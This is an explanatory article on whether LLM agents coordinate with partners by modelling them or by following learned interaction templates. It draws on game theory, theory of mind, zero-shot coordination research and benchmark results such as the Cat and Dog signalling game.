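# Do LLM agents model their partners or match familiar patterns when they coordinate?

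## What is the difference between modelling a partner and matching a pattern?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to make decisions. The model receives a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of possible actions, and it returns one of the actions. These agents increasingly have to work with each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding tools such as Cursor, in which agents running on different companies' models write code together.

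Two such agents may work together well because each has a partner model, which is information about this particular partner's behaviour, beliefs or intentions that the agent uses to choose its own action. Or they may both be following the same interaction template, a stock way of interacting that they learned in training. Features of the task trigger the template, and it runs the same way whoever the partner is. The score is often the same in both cases. The difference shows when the partner is unusual, because a template can't adjust.

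### The coordination problem

Coordination means choosing actions that succeed only if they fit what the other agent does. The simplest case has two players and two options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither cares which, and they cannot talk beforehand. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

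| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two good outcomes and the payoffs favour neither, so pure reasoning gives the players little help in choosing between them. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how rational players should choose among such outcomes. Under their theory, each player in this game picks at random, so the two fail to coordinate half of the time.

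People do better than that, often without knowing anything about the person they are trying to meet. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not agree on a plan first. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Meeting at Grand Central is no better than meeting anywhere else, and the answer does not depend on who the friend is.

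A solution that catches on can become a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only because both sides follow it. Driving on the right is the stock example. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of conventions is arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that account, a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked instead, and all of this must be common knowledge.

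Critics have doubted that conventions need this much thinking about other people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak by convention, though they don't know there are alternatives. Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, argued that an option standing out is no reason to choose it unless there is also reason to think the other person will choose it. Both points apply to LLM agents. They can follow a convention out of habit alone, as in Burge's society, but an agent that reasons its way to a focal point needs some expectation about the other player, even if it is only about what people in general do.

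### Theory of mind

The other way to coordinate is to model the partner, which requires an ability usually called theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states such as wants and beliefs to others. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. They then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and she chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

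Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood what the person wanted, but they took two rival explanations seriously. She might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have picked what she would do in the same situation, in which case changing the actor should not change her choice. The same explanations are possible for an LLM agent that seems to understand its partner.

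A partner model need not involve minds. *Chimpanzee minds* sets out a "behavioral abstraction hypothesis", on which a chimpanzee learns to group pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display, expects a charge to follow, and adjusts its own behaviour, all without any notion of what the other animal is thinking. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of theory of mind in LLMs. Literal theory of mind is predicting correctly what another agent will do or believes, and functional theory of mind is adapting one's own behaviour well to the particular agent one faces. They argue that the functional ability does not require an explicit model of the partner inside the agent, since reinforcement learning (training by reward) methods with and without explicit models can express the same behaviours.

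### Copies, strangers and teammates

Computer scientists have long trained game-playing programs through self-play, in which a program plays with a copy of itself. An early landmark was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon (1994). A self-play score is the score an agent earns with its own copy. For LLMs, Hayler and colleagues count it as self-play when two instances of the same model have the same prompt but different roles.

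Self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, works very well in chess and Go. In a cooperative game it can be badly misleading, because the copies may develop conventions that nobody else shares. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced cross-play, which scores an agent with an independently produced partner. The main test was Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Agents from one leading self-play method averaged about 24 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.5 with other agents from the same method. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

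The same paper called the general problem zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an independently developed partner without prior contact or practice together. Its simplest example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Guessing among the nine identical levers averages about 0.11, while choosing the tenth guarantees 0.9 if both players reason this way. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, pushes agents towards such solutions by pairing them with partners that relabel everything interchangeable in the game. It raised the Hanabi cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3. However, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that other-play can leave several incompatible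 solutions tied, with no consistent way to choose among them.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem than zero-shot coordination. Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005, and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). An agent joins teammates it has never met and has to work well with them without being able to agree on anything first. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as a special case in which every agent has the same reward. Hu and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether the agent has time to learn about the others while playing, which an ad hoc teammate typically does and a zero-shot agent cannot. Their distinction is more useful here because an agent that has never seen its partner act, and that nobody has briefed, can draw only on what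 partners are like in general.

### A ladder of dependence on the partner

It helps to write the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, as a function with three inputs:

aₜ = π(g, c, hₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, which may be partly random. The task g consists of the rules and payoffs. The surface cues c are the features of the presentation that do not affect the payoffs, such as the options' names and order and the language of the prompt. The history hₜ is the record of play with this partner so far. An LLM agent reads g, c and hₜ as a single text. Its weights do not change during play, so anything it learns from the partner's behaviour must come from hₜ.

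Surface cues have their own letter because LLMs respond to them. In one of Hayler and colleagues' signalling games, the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B could give up some of its payoff to reveal the answer to its partner. It did so less often after the researchers renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", although every payoff stayed the same.

Agents differ in which of these inputs their actions really depend on. Five cases make a rough ladder:

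1. The agent follows the task alone. Only g and c matter, and hₜ could be blank. Interaction templates belong here, as does a habit of always naming the first option on the list.
2. The agent reacts to the partner's last move. Now the latest entry in hₜ matters too, but the agent makes no prediction. Copying the partner is a rule of this kind.
3. The agent assumes a generic partner. From g and c it predicts what players in general would do, and it picks the best response, the action that earns most against that prediction. History drops out again. Choosing the 0.9 lever takes reasoning of this sort.
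4. The agent sorts the partner into a type, such as "always cooperates". History matters, but only through the label, so two partners with the same label get the same treatment.
5. The agent tracks this partner's own history. Details of hₜ can change the action even when they would not change the label.

The rungs are ordered by how much the agent's action depends on an estimate of its partner, not by how much history the agent reads, since an agent that assumes a generic partner reads none. Only agents on the top two rungs model their partner in the strict sense, because only they have information about the particular partner they face.

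### Twelve dinners

The restaurant game now runs for twelve evenings. The partner alternates between Luigi's (L) and Fabio's (F) for the first six evenings, then goes to Fabio's for the other six. Five invented agents, one for each rung, try to meet this partner. When they have no information to base a choice on, they all go to Luigi's.

The task-only agent follows a turn-taking script. It might have learned this from a similar game in which each player prefers a different restaurant, so taking turns is fair. The last-move agent goes wherever its partner did not go the evening before. The generic-partner agent expects anyone in such a game to take turns, starting at Luigi's, and responds to that expectation.

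The type-sorting agent considers three types of partner: one that always goes to Luigi's, one that always goes to Fabio's, and one that starts at Luigi's and switches every evening. It gives the types equal weight at first and assumes a 10% chance each evening that the partner departs from its type. After each dinner, it multiplies each type's weight by the probability that type gave to the partner's actual choice. This is Bayes' rule, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes many systems that work this way. The history-tracking agent looks at where the partner went last, finds the previous time the partner went there, and expects the partner to make the same next choice as it did then.

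| Agent | Evenings 1–6 | Evenings 7–12 | Dinners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choices | L F L F L F | F F F F F F | |
| Task alone | L F L F L F | L F L F L F | 9 |
| Last move | L F L F L F | L L L L L L | 6 |
| Generic partner | L F L F L F | L F L F L F | 9 |
| Partner type | L F L F L F | L L L L F F | 8 |
| This partner's history | L L L F L F | L F F F F F | 10 |

For the first six evenings, four of the five agents make identical choices and never miss, so an observer who saw only those evenings could not tell a fixed script from a fairly sophisticated inference. The fifth agent, the history-tracker, misses on evening 2 because it has no record of what this partner does after Luigi's and stays at Luigi's.

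Evening 7 doesn't distinguish the agents either, because they all go to Luigi's and miss their partners. On evening 8 the history-tracker and the script both switch to Fabio's, but on evening 9 the script returns to Luigi's and the tracker stays at Fabio's. The last-move agent and the type-sorter make the same choices until evening 11.

The type-sorter is slow to adapt because, after six evenings, it gives a weight of 99.7% to "switches every evening". Three surprises bring that type down to a tie with "always Fabio's", and a fourth changes the agent's choice. It then puts about 90% on "always Fabio's", which is a poor description of someone who went to Luigi's on three of the first six evenings. The true pattern was never on its list. Albrecht and Stone warn that the weights only compare the types with one another, so they cannot reveal that every type is wrong.

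The script and the generic-partner agent never part, however long the game runs. To separate them one has to change the payoffs and leave the partner alone. Suppose the two diners now want to avoid each other. An agent that expects turn-taking and responds to it would go to the opposite restaurant each evening. A script that the look of the game sets off would carry on as before. (How to build tests along these lines is a subject of its own.)

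The totals don't follow the ladder either. The script ignores the partner and still gets nine dinners, one more than the type-sorter, because anyone who takes turns will, half of the time, meet a partner who always goes to the same place. Reading the whole history doesn't guarantee a good partner model. Fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown introduced in 1951, counts how often the partner has chosen each option and responds to those counts. Here, with ties going to Luigi's, it would choose Luigi's for the first seven evenings and meet the partner on three of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions this weakness of overall counts, which miss a player who does one thing in odd rounds and another in even ones.

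### Two ends of a range

An agent can switch between matching patterns and modelling its partner. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker method from 2011 that starts by assuming the opponent plays the game-theoretic equilibrium, then shifts its predictions towards what the actual opponent does. Other systems start quickly from a ready-made list of types while they learn a new one. Premack and Woodruff also cautioned against treating association and theory of mind as mutually exclusive. They thought that expectations come from existing associations in highly familiar situations and from theories in novel ones. An LLM agent could likewise start with a turn-taking script and attend to its partner only once the script fails.

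It is usually better to ask whether an agent would have acted differently at a particular moment if this partner had behaved differently before. Asking whether the agent models its partner is usually too coarse.

Even then, the two accounts are hard to separate. The sequence L F L F L F F could mean that the partner has settled on Fabio's, made one mistake, or begun a longer cycle. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that players who learn from each other's past moves still need a shared sense of which patterns to carry forward, and that arriving at one is itself a coordination problem. An LLM agent would presumably get that sense from its training data. If so, even an agent that follows its partner's history closely relies on familiar patterns to interpret it.

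## How can a test tell the two apart?

The team's score is the easiest thing to measure, but a high score does not show whether agents are modeling their partners or matching familiar patterns. In the restaurant game, a script that ignored its partner did better than an agent that sorted partners into types. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a game always starts from the same position and involves no chance, a fixed list of moves for each player can earn the highest possible score, so neither player has to watch the other.

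A low score with strangers is also ambiguous, because it can come from unfamiliar positions as well as clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues studied Overcooked, a game often used to test coordination with new partners, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and have to put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. In each of five kitchens, they trained ten reinforcement learning agents (not LLMs) with copies of themselves (self-play), then paired them with each other (cross-play). In the kitchen called Counter Circuit, the average score fell from 163 in self-play to 59 in cross-play. They then trained ten more agents, again only with copies of themselves, but started the practice games from positions that mixed pairs had reached. The cross-play score rose to 140. Much of the original failure had therefore come from partners that moved a little differently and put the agent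 in positions it had never been in.

In the Button Game, a toy example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even. Yet Bobs trained with one Alice failed with others, who pressed different buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of them, without a model of any particular Alice.

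### Measuring prediction and adaptation separately

Riemer and colleagues turn the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind into two quantities. Let b₁, …, b_T be the partner's actions over T rounds, and b̂₁, …, b̂_T the agent's predictions of them. The literal theory of mind loss is

L = D(φ(b₁, …, b_T), φ(b̂₁, …, b̂_T))

Here φ translates actions into whatever the tester cares about, such as goals or beliefs, and D measures the distance between the truth and the prediction. In the paper's experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

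The functional theory of mind regret is

Δ = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

where rₜ is what the agent earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best response to this partner would have earned. A regret of zero means that nobody could have done better against this partner. In many games nobody can compute the best response. Total reward will then do instead, since for a given partner it ranks agents in the same order.

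In the restaurant game, the best response meets the partner on all twelve evenings, so the script has a regret of 3 and the type-sorter a regret of 4. The script has no literal loss, because it makes no predictions. If it were an LLM, we could ask it for predictions, but its answers might be unrelated to where it goes for dinner. Riemer and colleagues therefore compute a third number, the regret of a hypothetical agent that always plays the best response to the LLM's predictions. When this number is low and the LLM's actual regret is high, the LLM has a belief-action gap, meaning that it fails to act well on information it already holds about the partner. They found such gaps in several open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

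Regret also includes the payoff a player loses while learning how its partner plays. In rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move, a player that doesn't know the move can't expect to win the first round. A player that adapts very well can therefore still have a small regret over a long game.

Later work uses these terms more loosely. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a description of a speaker's mental state and asked which of four continuations of the conversation fitted it. They call this functional theory of mind. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly about 83% of the time, while most of the others scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. This is a hard test of prediction, but the model never has to choose its own action towards a partner, so under the definitions above it tests literal theory of mind.

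### Does the task reward adaptation?

A test of adaptation is worthless if the same behaviour is best with everyone. Riemer and colleagues propose a check. Draw two partners at random from the pool that the test uses. Work out the best response to the first, play it against the second, and note the regret per round. The average over all such draws is the measure:

E[Δ(best response to π′, played against π″) / T]

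where π′ and π″ are the policies of the two partners.

In an example game of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. There are three equally likely partners, who each repeat a single move. The table gives the regret per round.

| Prepared for | Meets Rock | Meets Paper | Meets Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (so throws Paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper (so throws Scissors) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
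| Scissors (so throws Rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that throws Paper beats Rock and gives up no points. Against Paper it ties when it could have won, giving up 1 point, and against Scissors it loses when it could have won, giving up 2. The average is 1.0 points for each row and for the whole table. Preparing for the wrong partner lowers the score substantially, so a consistently high score here would be real evidence of adaptation.

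The repeated prisoner's dilemma can give quite a different result. Suppose that each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. If the partners ignore the agent's moves, defecting earns the agent more in every round, whether the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). The best response is therefore the same for every partner, and the measure is 0. An agent that always defects would have no regret even though it had learned nothing about its partners.

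The result depends on the pool of partners as well as on the game. Suppose the pool instead contains one partner that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Over ten rounds, the best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect at the end, for 32 points. Constant defection would earn 14, a regret of 1.8 per round. Using the cooperative plan against the constant defector gives a regret of 0.9 per round. Two of the four possible draws pair a partner with itself and add nothing, so the measure is (1.8 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.68.

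Testers can also design tasks that require agents to adapt to their partners. OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, includes kitchens where agents can't coordinate with strangers by following a fixed policy and have to settle on a protocol while they play. Agents struggled in these kitchens with every training method the researchers tried.

A high value on this measure does not rule out every shortcut. If the pool contains only a few familiar partner types, an agent can do well by sorting partners into those types but may still fail with a partner that fits none of them.

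### Changing one thing at a time

The formula aₜ = π(g, c, hₜ) suggests how to go further. A tester can change the surface cues or the history, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes. The tester can also look for the partner model itself, by questioning the agent or examining the network. The main designs are these:

| Design | If the agent models its partner | If the agent follows a template | What can confound the result |
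|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared history | Coordination suffers | Little changes | The history may also hold information about the task |
| Substitute the partner | Actions move towards the best response to the new partner | Actions stay the same, and the score depends on whether they happen to fit | The new partner may lead the agent into unfamiliar positions, or may just play better or worse |
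| Rename the actions or the game | Choices stay the same under the new names | Choices may change with the names | New names have associations of their own, and a template may respond to the payoffs instead |
| Change the partner mid-task | Mistakes at first, then recovery | The old behaviour continues | A rule that reacts to the last move also recovers, and an agent with a strong expectation may recover slowly |
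| Ask for a prediction and compare it with the action | The two fit together, and both change with the partner | The action does not depend on the prediction | The question may prompt reasoning that would not otherwise occur |
| Read or alter internal states | Information about the partner is there, and altering it changes the action accordingly | The information is missing, or altering it makes no difference | The network may hold information that it never uses, and alterations may damage other abilities |

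None of these tests is decisive alone, and some work best in pairs, such as renaming and substitution. Renaming changes the cues and keeps the history, while substitution does the reverse. If an agent changes its behaviour when the names change but not when the partner changes, it is very probably following a template.

An agent that responds when its partner is replaced isn't necessarily modeling that partner, because an agent that only copies its partner's last move can also respond. To rule out copying, testers should have both partners make the same last move after different histories. They also need to change the payoffs to distinguish an agent following a script from one that reasons about partners in general.

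LLM agents make one confound easier to handle because they read the whole situation as text. A tester can leave the current position unchanged and edit only the record of the partner's earlier actions, so that the agent faces a familiar position with a different partner. But the edited record may itself be unusual. Riemer and colleagues note that LLMs playing with each other tend to produce histories familiar from training, and chose very simple partners partly to avoid this.

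Researchers can also remove the partners' shared history after the interaction is over. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) does this by combining records from two real pairs into artificial pairs, called pseudo-dyads, whose members share a task but no history. The paper describes this as a diagnostic check rather than a causal test, since nobody reruns the interaction.

### Asking the agents

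*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test the skills involved in coordination separately. Its benchmark had three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 situations from four cooperative games, including Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. One question tested whether the model understood the environment, another whether it could work out what its partner intended or needed, and the third whether it could choose the best next action. The best model, a GPT-4-turbo version from January 2024, answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly but fewer than 40% of the action questions. Some open-weight models did worse than random guessing on the action questions.

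Agashe and colleagues also had the models play the games. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo did about as well as agents trained on the game, or better, but in Hanabi it averaged only 13.3 out of 25, while trained agents score around 24. For Hanabi they had added a step in which the model interpreted its partner's actions before choosing its own, and another in which it checked its answer. Without the interpretation step the score fell to 10.3, and without both steps it fell to 4.3.

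This looks like evidence that the LLM can use a model of its partner if something makes it build one. But the interpretation step also gives the LLM more text to reason with, so a comparison with an equally long step about something else would have been informative. The largest drop came from removing the check for moves that end the game early, and that check need not involve the partner.

Their cross-play result is equally ambiguous. In a set of three games, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with two versions of an unfamiliar trained agent. A trained agent that scored 23.7 with its own copy fell to 11.3 and 8.0 with the same two partners. The LLM may have adapted to its partners, but sensible play according to the published rules might have produced the same scores. The LLM had no private conventions from self-play to lose, and the unfamiliar agents had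 learned in training to give hints that anyone can interpret.

*LLM-Coordination* asks its questions outside the games, whereas *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) questions agents after every action about the state of the task, their teammates' intentions and their own reasoning. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6 and Llama 4 on four tasks from research on human teams. In one, DayTrader, each agent divides its money between a private investment that is certain to double and a shared pot that can earn the group more.

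In some runs, Chen and colleagues instructed the agents to track their teammates and maintain a shared understanding. As these groups grew from three members to nine, reported confidence in that understanding rose slightly for three of the four models, but cooperation fell for all four. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.86, while the share of investments that went to the pot fell from 83% to 64%. Llama 4's confidence stayed at 0.89, while its cooperation fell from 83% to 13%.

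This result is not necessarily a belief-action gap, although Chen and colleagues read it as a gap between what agents report and what they do. The figure measures the agents' confidence, and an agent can be confidently wrong about its teammates. DayTrader also rewards selfishness. In one failed run, an agent noted that the others had confirmed they were putting private investments first, and the group settled on doing that. These agents may have understood each other well. To find a belief-action gap, a tester has to score the reported beliefs against what the teammates did next, and then compare each action with the best response to those beliefs.

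### Testing the group as a whole

Another approach is to look for structure in what agents do rather than in what they say. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

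The tests rest on a way of dividing up information that Riedl and Rosas explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). Two sources can carry information about a target in four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the target is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict this, but seeing both gives the answer, so all the information is synergistic.

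One of Riedl's tests applies the idea to the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next error. The bracketed terms measure how well each agent's present guess, on its own, predicts the group's next error. A positive S indicates that the group as a whole carries predictive information that its members, taken one by one, do not. Redundancy lowers S because the bracketed terms count shared information once for every agent that has it.

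Such measures can easily be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with scrambled versions of the same data. One method mixes up which agent made which guess. The other shifts the agents' sequences of guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's own habits but removes any coordination between them. This second method has much the same purpose as a pseudo-dyad.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts: the plain rules, the rules plus a personality for each agent, and personalities plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. The success rates did not differ significantly. But under the third prompt, the guesses of three agents taken together carried clear information about the group's next error, while under the other two this information was indistinguishable from zero. Agents given the third prompt also differed from each other more consistently.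 This shows that groups with similar scores can coordinate in different ways.

This result is much weaker evidence that the agents model one another. They never observed any individual partner, so they could at most form an expectation about other players in general. Riedl suggests that the third prompt led them to converge on something like a focal point, and warns that synergy also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. On the main test for synergy, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl and Rosas add that the theory does not determine what to count as a part, which target to predict, what interval to predict it over, or how to measure redundancy, so a claim of synergy always depends on those choices.

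### The scaffold can supply the convention

An LLM agent consists of a model and its scaffold, which is the prompts, memory and code around the model. Changing the scaffold can change a test's result even when the model stays the same. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares models of different sizes in a version of Overcooked. When the instructions spelled out how to collaborate, larger models did better in self-play and cross-play. Without such instructions, the models struggled to find their own method, and larger models did not consistently do better.

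Explicit instructions can thus act as a convention. If both agents get the same instructions, a good score may reflect how well they follow directions, even when the models come from different companies. A shared scaffold can reintroduce the prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to exclude.

Advice about teamwork can also help on one task and hurt on another. Chen and colleagues' instructions to track teammates raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's cooperation from 0% to 83% in DayTrader with three agents. The same kind of instructions cut GPT-5.5's accuracy from 100% to 0% in a task where agents with limited communication had to pool scattered facts to choose the best candidate. All accuracy figures for that task are multiples of a third, so a handful of votes may account for the drop.

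Test results also depend on how the model's prediction is obtained. Riemer and colleagues found that the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B correctly predicted a fixed partner in rock-paper-scissors 97% of the time when they took the prediction from its next-word probabilities, but 60% of the time when they asked it a question. A single prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a model can predict its partner. Comparisons between partners need the same scaffold, and a conclusion about the model itself should hold across several scaffolds.

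### Does the route matter if the behaviour is the same?

One could object that these tests aren't worth the effort. If an agent can adapt well without an explicit partner model, as Riemer and colleagues argue, why does it matter which of two identically behaving agents has one?

The objection is right when the partners are known in advance. The Bob that trained on random button presses works with every Alice, so a partner model would add nothing. But a test includes only some of the partners an agent will meet. How the agent chooses matters because we can use it to predict behaviour outside the test. In the restaurant game, an observer who knew how the script and the history-tracker chose could have predicted that they would choose differently on the ninth evening.

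There are also mathematical reasons to think that behaviour and model cannot come apart indefinitely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, one can extract a predictive model of the environment from its choices alone. Their method offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that". Its choice indicates which of the two is more achievable, and enough choices pin down the probabilities. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error in an extracted probability P is no more than

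√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11. The method recovers nothing from an agent that is only good at goals one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better.

Their theorem is about environments, so applying it to partners is an extrapolation. One can treat a partner as part of the environment if it responds in a fixed way and the agent can see everything relevant, but partners that learn violate the first condition. Still, the result suggests that the objection is most plausible for narrow tests. An agent that did well with many kinds of partner on many long tasks would have to contain something equivalent to a model of how they respond.

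Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to the case of an unknown partner. Their agent faces one of several hidden conditions and has to infer which one from experience. They proved that if two conditions require different actions in the same observed situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in the two cases. If the two conditions are two partners, their bound implies that someone who saw only the agent's memory could tell the partners apart at least 90% of the time. This assumes that the agent always reaches the situation in question, that future rewards count as much as present ones, and that the agent's shortfall with each partner is a tenth of what the right choice in that situation is worth.

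The condition about different actions is essential because an agent need not remember anything about its partners when one action is good enough for both. For example, defection is good enough against partners that ignore the agent's moves. Riemer and colleagues' measure is also zero in these cases.

An LLM agent's prompt usually contains the full record of play, so in one sense its memory always distinguishes partners that have behaved differently. The theorem is more informative if "memory" means the internal state from which the model computes its action. Even then, Yamin and colleagues show only that this state must contain information that distinguishes the partners. That information could be a detailed model of the partner or a single label.

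## Do agents coordinate by recognising familiar games and conventions?

An LLM agent with no information about its partner can still coordinate with it if both happen to follow the same convention. LLMs' training data contains many conventions, which should help. But an agent can also wrongly treat its own habit as a convention that everyone shares. Hayler and colleagues tested both possibilities in a set of small cooperative games, many of them from earlier research on zero-shot coordination. In the prompts, they told the agents to expect independently produced partners and to aim for a high score with them.

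The tests covered two kinds of agent. A text agent reads what has happened so far and picks one action at a time. A code agent writes a program for both players before the game starts. The researchers then run one player from its program with the other from another agent's program.

### The Cat and Dog game

In Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice moves first and controls a light on Bob's side of the wall. The two share every reward.

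| Player | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, because Alice pays 5 and Bob then guesses correctly for 10. The light is free, so it earns the full 10 if both players agree on what it means. But "on" could just as well mean cat as dog. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light in the way Alice intends. If Bob guesses, signalling is worth

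10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

on average. This beats the sure 5 only if p is greater than 0.75. For two strangers with no reason to prefer either convention, p is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing, so Alice should remove the wall. If she signals anyway, Bob should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure of what she meant.

Everything therefore depends on p, an estimate of how partners in general would read the light. Like the generic-partner agent in the restaurant game, an agent with a good estimate would do well without any record of its partner.

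Most of the text agents did badly. When Hayler and colleagues paired models from different companies, average scores were well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither convention was inherently preferable and that removing the wall was very safe. It then tried for the 10 points, matching "on" with cat on the grounds that taking an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning and called "on" for dog the natural convention. It guessed dog without considering that it could decline to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

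Gemini 3 Pro chose the same convention every time, so it coordinated well with copies of itself. Several other models had no convention. The researchers put each model in the same position 100 times, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B always turned the light on, regardless of which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so his guesses would earn zero on average even if he were sure of what it meant.

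Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best approach by reasoning. As Alice, they removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess when they saw only the light. With reasoning switched off, the probabilities they gave to each action implied much worse play.

### New words, and a copy as a partner

Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think remove the wall less often, but made the GPT models remove it more often. Under the new names, Qwen3-14B more often took the single point and ended the game, and translating the whole game into German increased this further.

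A model can be right to respond to wording, because words can make one reading of a signal more likely than another and so change p. This might justify the GPT models' change, since "on" and "off" suggest an order that "red" and "blue" do not. It can't justify the opposite change in Qwen3-14B and OLMo. If strangers are less likely to agree on how to read the colours, those two models had more reason to remove the wall.

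In another version, the prompt said that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. The value of p should be highest for a copy, so signalling more would be reasonable. GPT-5.2 did signal more, and removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. But it now turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so its copy could not have learned anything from the signal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so only about half of the time. They also guessed more often as Bob. These agents behaved as if they shared a natural convention with their copies, although they had no consistent convention.

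Newer models have done better with copies of themselves in other games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. They told each model that its counterpart was the same model. On their scale, 0 is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four.

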